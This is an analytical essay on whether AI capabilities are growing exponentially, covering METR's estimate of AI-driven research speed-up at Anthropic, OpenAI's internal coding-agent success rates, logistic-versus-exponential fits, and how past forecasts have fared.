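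METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on training, staff numbers, the use of AI and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which all compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

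| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same data, analysed in other ways | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

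Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same pace of progress before and after it. The internal models' scores don't fit that pattern. Claude Fable 5.2's above-trend ECI score is public, but Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point" on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

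*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and Anthropic has attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

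The biggest weakness of this evidence is that the public can't check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

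METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its estimate is therefore best treated as the judgement of well-informed outsiders rather than a measurement others can repeat. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

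### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from computing power and from better algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with computing power still contributing one, means that algorithms have to contribute three. Cotra allows for uncertainty and assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before.
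2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so labour is only one of the things that produce better algorithms. In Cotra's model, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power for experiments. If the computing power stays the same, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more help just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up in labour may be about tenfold.

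A tenfold speed-up would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. It is encouraging that this roughly matches Cotra's result, but people aren't very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra's result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the pace had risen only 1.3-fold, algorithms would have to contribute 1.6 units instead of three, and the second step would give 2.6 times as much labour instead of nine.

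Cotra's larger worry is a possible feedback loop in which better AI speeds up researchers, who then build still better AI sooner. A naive extrapolation, as Cotra calls it, leads to superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings already meet it. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed from current ones.

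### Is the feedback strong enough?

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks AI contributes to its own development, but far too weakly to cause an intelligence explosion. Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, but still expects AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology. The main reason to doubt an explosion is diminishing returns, since ideas get harder to find and each further step takes exponentially more resources. Developers may therefore need better AI just to maintain the present pace of progress.

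Some of the public data fit this. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that OpenAI researchers' recent use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been growing at that rate. If that continued for a year, use would grow 4,000-fold, and nothing suggests that research is speeding up nearly that much. But the researchers started from low use and presumably gave agents the most valuable work first.

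A simple calculation, which is not Naam's own model, illustrates how strong the feedback must be for progress to sustain itself. Suppose one unit of progress made by people and extra chips improves AI enough to produce a further s units. Those produce s² more, which produce s³, and so on. If s is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − s), so the feedback speeds up progress by a fixed factor. If s is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and progress can continue without further input from people or extra chips. If the feedback needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach 1, then s is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI raises the pace of progress by only 11–25%.

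METR's figures can go into the same formula, where s is AI's share of all current progress. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 of every 2 units, so s is 0.4.

| Current pace | AI's contribution | s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the earlier pace | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 0.53 |

METR's central estimate implies feedback at least twice as strong as Naam's, but the lowest of the three figures is within Naam's range, and none of them is close to 1. Naam wrote in September, six weeks before METR published its assessment, and warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data was needed.

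The more important question is whether s is rising. As AI gets better at research, it can take over more of the work, which pushes s up. Diminishing returns and the need for experiments push it down. Cotra's square-root formula assumes that more labour can always make up for a lack of computing power. But if every new idea needs a certain amount of computing power to test, beyond some point faster researchers would just spend longer waiting for results.

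If s stays at 0.4, progress follows a steeper straight line on the ECI and a faster exponential on METR's time horizon. If s climbs to 0.8, progress becomes three times as fast as at 0.4, and the time horizon grows superexponentially while s is rising. METR's estimate is an average over one year, so it can't show whether s is steady or rising.

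## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Gains on tests do carry over to real work, but AI agents inside OpenAI and Google finish far shorter tasks on their own than their benchmark scores suggest. OpenAI's agents have clearly become better at its researchers' real tasks. Depending on how one interprets the four published success rates, the estimated doubling time for task length can be four months or a year and a half.

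### Minutes instead of hours

In November 2026, Naam compared the time horizons of agents at work inside the two companies with the horizons forecasters project, all at 80% success. A ratio of 33 means that the projected tasks would take a person 33 times as long as the tasks agents actually handle.

| Projection | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
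| From the ECI scores of the same models | 33 | 41 |
| From the original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the ECI frontier on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

For the first and last rows, Naam converted ECI scores into METR time horizons and divided the result by each company's own figure. In the last row, dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same two figures throughout, the first row compares them with projections of 6.6 and 6.2 hours, and the middle row compares them with 22 and 17 hours from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent.

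The first row is the fairest test of benchmarks because both sides of the ratio refer to the same models. The last row also includes the gap between those models and the best ones, so the difference between 33 and 133 isn't a change over time.

Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models, and attributes much of the problem to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks.

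Twelve minutes is also much shorter than some of the tasks OpenAI described two months earlier. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI wrote that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI is describing what agents can achieve with a person steering them, while the twelve-minute figure is for tasks they complete alone four times out of five.

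### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's data come from tasks its own staff gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged from each session whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any chart point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

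In November, OpenAI published a follow-up with the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the follow-up's figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates on both groups of tasks are far below 80%, so an 80% horizon has to come from shorter tasks or a fitted curve. Applying METR's logistic curve to the October figures gives a rough horizon of 2.2 hours at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80%, if the two groups represent tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

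Using the 80% horizon makes the gap look wider. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is typically about five times the 80% horizon, so Naam's 6.6-hour projection corresponds to about 33 hours at 50% success. That is 15 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, which is still a large gap but less than half the gap at 80%.

### Why is the gap so wide?

Part of the 33-fold gap may arise because the two sets of estimates describe different people. METR's task lengths are for skilled people who are new to the code, and in its small test such people took 5–18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI says only that its estimates are the time a human would take. If it meant its own researchers, a task it rates at 12 minutes would take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours, and the gap would shrink to about two- to sevenfold.

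The ban on intervention also matters because METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while a researcher's first request often leaves something out. According to the September report, over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% success rate without help would imply a rate above 70% with help. Some interventions rescue an agent that has gone wrong and others only supply information the researcher forgot to mention, but the unaided figure excludes successes that involved either kind.

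Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably has the opposite effect, making the agents look better than they are. Open-ended work is harder to judge, so the remaining tasks are likely to be more clearly defined than the average request.

One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the ECI may be a poor basis for projecting time horizons, which is a good objection to the biggest ratios. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at about 165 at the start of September. Ho and colleagues' published formula converts this to about 30 hours at 50% success and six hours at 80%. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is more than four times the six-hour estimate. Using six hours instead would reduce the ratio of 133 to about 30.

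But the ECI can't be the whole explanation, because METR's own measurements leave a similar gap. METR's latest time horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week at 50% success, which suggests around eight hours at 80%, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 4.5 ECI points per doubling, Anthropic's models would need a lead of some 23 points, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Its public models have no such lead, since Claude Fable 5.2 was only five points above GPT-6 Astra in November. Hong also tried Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's work, and like the other five models he tested, it fell short of the standard for employees.

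Anthropic's unreleased models are better, but probably not by enough to close the gap. METR estimated that Anthropic had progressed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Over a year, that adds roughly 13 points to the usual 15, or three doublings. So even if OpenAI hadn't sped up, a fourfold gap would remain.

### A lower level or slower growth?

A large gap between the benchmark and real-work horizons doesn't by itself count against exponential progress. Suppose the benchmark horizon is 6.6 hours and doubles every four months, while the real-work horizon is 12 minutes. The table shows what happens if the real-work horizon also doubles every four months, and if it doubles every eight.

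| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon | 6.6 hours | 53 hours | 422 hours |
| Real work, doubling every 4 months | 12 minutes | 1.6 hours | 13 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Real work, doubling every 8 months | 12 minutes | 34 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 93 | 264 |

If progress on real work has the same doubling time as progress on the benchmark, it stays 20 months behind. The difference in hours keeps growing, but the ratio stays the same. If its doubling time is longer, real work falls further behind, though its growth is still exponential. Evidence that progress on real work isn't exponential would have to show that its doubling time keeps getting longer.

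Naam does claim that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew "dramatically more slowly" from June to October than either AI 2027 or the extrapolated METR trend predicts. This is a more serious challenge than the ratios, but it covers only four months. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would double just once in that period, and a change in the mix of tasks could easily hide that.

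The longer comparison from March to October doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on the success rate. Fitting METR's curve to each month gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both rows come from the same four success rates. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the October curve is flatter. Extending a flatter curve back to 80% success gives a short horizon, even though agents improved on both groups of tasks. If the slope instead stayed at METR's average, the 2–4 hour tasks imply that the horizon doubled every 4.0 months and the 4–8 hour tasks imply that it doubled every 3.3 months, about the same as on METR's own tests.

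The 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is more reliable than the 80% horizon of 16 minutes, because 2.2 hours is within the range of the data and 16 minutes is far outside it. Success rates on tasks that take less than an hour would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon.

OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers now assign harder work of the same length, and overstate it if researchers have learned which requests agents handle well. OpenAI's September report described a shift towards higher-level and longer tasks, which makes the first possibility quite plausible.

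### What if some tasks are impossible?

Naam's third and last objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. These tasks count as failures even though nobody could succeed at them.

The next table repeats the calculation for different invented shares of impossible tasks. Each calculation leaves these tasks out of both months and fits the curve to the rest.

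| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4 months |

Impossible tasks could therefore explain only part of the gap in level. Even if 30% of tasks were impossible, October's horizon would be 78 minutes, well short of six hours. But impossible tasks could explain most or all of the apparent slowdown, because a small number of unavoidable failures affects the measured horizon more as agents get better at the other tasks.

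The number of impossible tasks is unknown. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, so at most 21% of those tasks were impossible. The share could be higher for other kinds of work.

### Which work lags?

Monitoring training runs had the highest success rate in OpenAI's range. Writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers, had the lowest, at 25%. Both figures cover August to mid-October. The odds of success differ about 11-fold. On METR's usual slope, the odds fall by that much when a task is about 16 times as long.

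This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that AI is good at work a computer can check and bad at the rest, because programmers can test whether serving code runs and how fast it is. The difficulty may be that such code has to fit into a large existing system, where a change that passes its own test can cause problems elsewhere.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work. Most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, and they agree that progress on these has been rapid. But when they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

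That is strong evidence that agents can't yet do such research well, but it doesn't show that the chasm is growing. A rejected paper can be hopeless or nearly good enough, and a single round of reviews can't reveal a trend. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise regularly with newer models, which would help, especially if the reviewers give scores as well as verdicts. Hong's result has the same limitation, because a model can improve a lot and still fall short of the standard for an employee.

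The little evidence on growth suggests that AI is improving both on tests and at real work. It includes METR's verdicts on AI-designed tests and its results on messier tasks. Neither rules out a widening gap between tests and real work, because the verdicts are too coarse to give a growth rate and a computer could still check the messier tasks.

User complaints are weaker evidence. Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, covers a report that Google's new model did worse in everyday use than expected from its benchmark scores. Google disagreed, and without a count of successes and failures, we can't tell how common the problem was.

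### Unreliable but useful

An agent can be worth using even if it succeeds less than 80% of the time. If a task takes three hours and checking the answer takes five minutes, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves a lot of work. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the researchers probably wouldn't have offered that much for a tool that only did well on tests.

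There are also signs of this in how researchers work. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels. Several teams noticed falling attendance at their troubleshooting office hours, and one ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

Speeding up some of a project's tasks doesn't speed up the whole project by the same factor. Suppose that agents take over 60% of the work on a research project and do it ten times as fast. The project then takes 46% of its former time, so it goes 2.2 times as fast. Even if the agents were instantaneous, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 40%.

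At OpenAI, very little of what agents write is high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judge the results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying, "Humans are still central to AI development". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly found that AI was automating some components of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the research from end to end.

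## What would count against exponential progress?

The strongest formal challenge to the exponential trend uses METR's own data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued doubling. They published in February and expected the two curves to diverge in July, so later results can test their forecast.

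### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of 15 record-setting AI models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. A logistic curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway up, and then flattens. METR had tried such a curve and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth was already over.

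They also propose a reason why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. Their second formula splits an AI model's time horizon into two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what the AI model can do without working through a problem at length, and "reasoning" is what working through it adds. Reasoning is zero for models that can't do this, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the weight of each part. The parts multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base. On this account, base ability grew quickly until more data and bigger models became too expensive, and reasoning then became the main source of progress. If each technology follows its own S-curve and a new one takes off as the last one flattens, total progress can look exponential until no new one arrives.

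The formula also needs a link function, which turns an AI model's release date into a value for each part. Ge and colleagues tried three. Each part eventually levels off with the logistic link, while with the exponential link it keeps growing by the same factor in each period. The third link is a spline, a curve made of joined pieces that can follow bends in the data.

They compared the results by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical miss in minutes, assuming the horizons are in minutes.

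| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, logistic link | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, spline link | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, exponential link | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

In the logistic version of the two-part formula, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

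### What does a good fit prove?

A close fit to 15 past results is weak evidence for a plateau. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so if both are fitted by minimising the same error, the logistic curve will always fit at least as well. The two-part formula is even more flexible, because its logistic version has six adjustable numbers. At most seven of the 15 AI models were reasoning models, and the predicted inflection point for reasoning was more than six months after the last of them.

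The error measure also favours the single logistic curve, because Ge and colleagues chose that curve to minimise this error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part formulas to passes and failures on individual tasks. These differences explain why the exponential two-part formula has eight times the error of METR's plain exponential in the table, even though it becomes a plain exponential when γ₂ is zero and so should do at least as well. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

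Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest AI models. If a curve puts GPT-2's horizon at 200 seconds instead of two, it is wrong by a factor of 100 but adds only 11 to the total squared error. If it puts GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes 10% too high, it adds 188. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 mistake would count over 2,000 times as much as the GPT-5 one. Both scales are valid, but testing whether the growth factor is the same in every period requires a measure that gives the early periods some weight.

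Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of logistic curves with staggered inflection points grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve passes its inflection point, and finally levels off. On a logarithmic scale, such a product can only get flatter, but METR's trend got steeper around 2024. The two-part formula can also get steeper, because its "1 +" lets reasoning start from nothing and grow rapidly later, but the proof omits that term.

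The paper calls continued exponential growth plausible, and its stated aim is only to show how fragile forecasts of that growth are. *Position*, a version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has the same aim but a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

### The forecast and the results

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the June 2025 inflection date implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's measurements from around then as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the curve was at about 1 hour 40 minutes in early June, its ceiling was about 3 hours 20 minutes.

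An AI model had probably exceeded that ceiling before the paper appeared. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours, but Ge and colleagues' data end with the previous record. The lower bound of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.8 hours, so this result wasn't decisive by itself. Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours.

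The next table compares the forecasts with METR's November result. In the table, "METR's trend" assumes that the time horizon doubles every seven months, starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Every forecast in the last column is 55% longer, because GPT-5's horizon rose by that much when METR enlarged its set of tasks.

| Forecast for November 2026 | On the original tasks | Adjusted for newer tasks |
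|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | At most 3.3 hours | At most 5 hours |
| Two parts, logistic link | Under 10 hours | Under 16 hours |
| METR's trend | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Reported result | – | About 40 hours |

The two-part forecast falls below METR's trend because it flattens after July. The adjustment is rough because METR changed its tasks again in November. But the single logistic curve could fit only if the estimated human times for the new tasks were about eight times too long. Faisal also reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, but a plateau should have made it longer.

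These results also refute METR's seven-month trend as a forecast for 2026, because growth was faster than either side had projected. A later plateau is still possible, and the limits on money, chips and data are better reasons to expect one than the shape of the 2025 data.

### Two curves that agree today

Logistic and exponential curves start out very much alike. METR warns that tiny differences in early data can therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The table below shows three invented curves that all pass through 40 hours today. One is an exponential that doubles every four months. The other two are logistic curves that start at the same pace but have ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000 hours.

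| | 2 years ago | 1 year ago | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38 minutes | 5.0 hours | 40 hours | 320 | 2,560 | 20,480 |
| Ceiling of 10,000 hours | 38 minutes | 5.0 hours | 40 hours | 311 | 2,045 | 6,728 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 hours | 39 minutes | 5.2 hours | 40 hours | 250 | 727 | 955 |

The curves' past values differ by at most 4%, while the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on that result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." No analysis of such data could tell the curves apart, even though the highest is 21 times the lowest three years from now.

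A logistic curve also gives little warning before it flattens. Its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only a tenth slower, so a doubling time that started at four months has lengthened to about 4.4 months. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 3.5 to 5.3 months, which is too wide to reveal that change. About a year later, the curve reaches half its ceiling and the doubling time is eight months.

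*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds the same problem in the real data. It fits four curves to the growth of AI ability up to December 2025, and all four fit about equally well. One is a straight line, which means steady exponential growth in task length, two speed up, and one levels off. Between mid-2031 and late 2033, the straight line reaches tasks that would take a person 125 years. One of the accelerating curves could reach them as early as July 2028, while the curve that levels off almost never reaches one-month tasks.

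Better statistics on the same data can't settle this, which is why Epoch AI scored its eight curves on later AI models.

### How have forecasts fared?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Among the groups Todd scored, mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

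| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
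| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: no | None so far |

Todd made the first two forecasts in August 2025, and they were higher than most people's. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Most forecasters were right about GDP and employment, so the results don't show that people underestimate everything about AI.

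Cotra's forecasts show how quickly a careful estimate can go out of date. The long-run trend pointed to a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and in January Cotra forecast 24 to allow for faster recent growth. Seven weeks later, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The horizon in November was about 40 hours, so the first forecast was too low and the second will probably turn out too high, although METR's new tasks make the comparison rough.

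Other forecasts of rapid progress have also been too high. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. A reader replying to tdo pointed out that one projection in AI 2027 put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The reader doubted that any model would close that gap in time, and none did. But the 80% horizon reached three hours the following April, so the projection was off by months rather than years.

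The group behind AI 2027 has since been surprised in the other direction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's study of Anthropic that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November at under 4%. If METR's uncertain estimate is right, the group's forecasts were far off.

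### What does a low forecast show?

As with McKinsey's revised dates, a forecast that comes in too low shows only that progress was faster than expected. The horizon rose from five hours in November 2025 to about 40 a year later, so a forecast of 16 hours was too low. But the growth could have been linear, at 35 hours a year, or exponential, at a factor of eight a year. For February 2026, linear growth gives about 12 hours and exponential growth about eight. METR measured about 12, but the measurement was far too uncertain to distinguish between them. The longer record does count against linear growth, because the best horizon had grown by only about an hour in the two years to February 2025.

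Repeated forecasting misses are more informative than a single one, especially once forecasters have learned from the early misses. If growth is exponential and forecasters adopt the right doubling time, their later errors should be smaller, with some too high and some too low. But if the doubling time keeps shrinking, anyone who extends the latest trend will keep guessing too low.

Todd gives two reasons for the early misses. One was averaging the slower trend before 2024 with the faster one since. The other was treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent on a logarithmic scale is a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate, as we would expect if progress were a faster but fairly steady exponential. Cotra's overshoot also fits a steady exponential, while Lifland and colleagues'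 surprise suggests further acceleration. I wouldn't put much weight on this pattern, because it comes from only a few forecasters who share much of the same data. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise complain that the whole field has too few settled forecasts to show whose methods work.

### Claims that can't fail

Both the exponential claim and the sceptical one can be defended in ways that no result could count against. The easiest way to protect the exponential claim is to change the measure whenever one saturates. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that an exponential curve fitted to scores on Humanity's Last Exam would pass 100% in early 2027. The best score in November 2026 was 74%, with tools, which is close to that curve, but the curve must fail within months because no score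 can exceed 100%. Someone could then switch to a harder exam, fit a new exponential to its first few scores, and repeat this indefinitely. A sceptic can similarly present each saturated exam as proof of a plateau.

Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so researchers need new tests. To keep the claim of exponential progress testable, they should run the old and new tests on the same AI models and publish the trend on both. METR (2026) did this when it enlarged its set of tasks. Without both trends, readers might have mistaken the shorter doubling time on the new tasks for faster progress.

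The claim of a coming plateau is also hard to disprove. Ge and colleagues expect one "unless significant breakthroughs happen", so if growth continues, anyone can say that a breakthrough must have occurred. To make the claim testable, they would have to state in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how often they expect one.

Both sides can avoid being proved wrong by keeping their dates and rates vague. The claim that AI will level off eventually is probably true, but it gives no information about the next five years. No slowdown can disprove the claim that AI is improving exponentially if its supporters never name a doubling time. They can also choose the starting year, or switch between 50% and 80% success rates. On OpenAI's internal tasks, that switch alone changed the estimated doubling time from five months to 19.

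A testable claim specifies the measure, the dates and a result that would refute it. One forecast in *METR Time Horizons* nearly meets this standard. It says that if the pace of early 2026 continues, AI models will have time horizons of about six months in early 2028. Sarma and colleagues want governments to agree on such markers in advance, for example AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks.

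### Four claims and how to test them

The table applies this to METR's 50% time horizon, starting from about 40 hours in November 2026. A year later, the horizon would reach about 400 hours if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, or 75 hours if it grew linearly at the past year's rate. Measurements are often wrong by a factor of two, so the table allows a factor of three on either side of 400 hours.

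All four tests depend on tasks well beyond 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If METR runs out of long tasks, its chart may flatten even if AI is still improving. Kinniment and colleagues already say in their title that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". The tests also depend on METR's method staying the same. The error that METR corrected in March 2026 had made growth look too fast by shortening the weakest models' horizons and lengthening the strongest ones'.

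| Claim | What would count against it | Data needed | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential: task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months | A horizon below 130 hours or above 1,200 in November 2027, or a run of new models that all fall on the same side of the trend | Several record-setting models measured on one set of tasks | Good fit since 2024, but a single rate since 2019 fits less well because growth sped up |
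| Speeding up: the doubling time keeps shrinking | A doubling time that is no shorter at the end of 2027 than in 2026 | Doubling times for at least three separate periods, precise enough to tell three months from four | Clear speed-up around 2024; signs of another in 2026, but too little public evidence |
| Linear: task length grows by the same number of hours each year | A gain of far more than 35 hours in the next year | Measurements over several years, since one year can't separate a line from a curve | Refuted by the record since 2019 |
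| Levelling off: task length is approaching a ceiling | New records far above the stated ceiling, with no lengthening of the doubling time | A ceiling and a date stated in advance, and tasks much longer than the ceiling | The forecast of a plateau in 2026 failed; a later one is possible |
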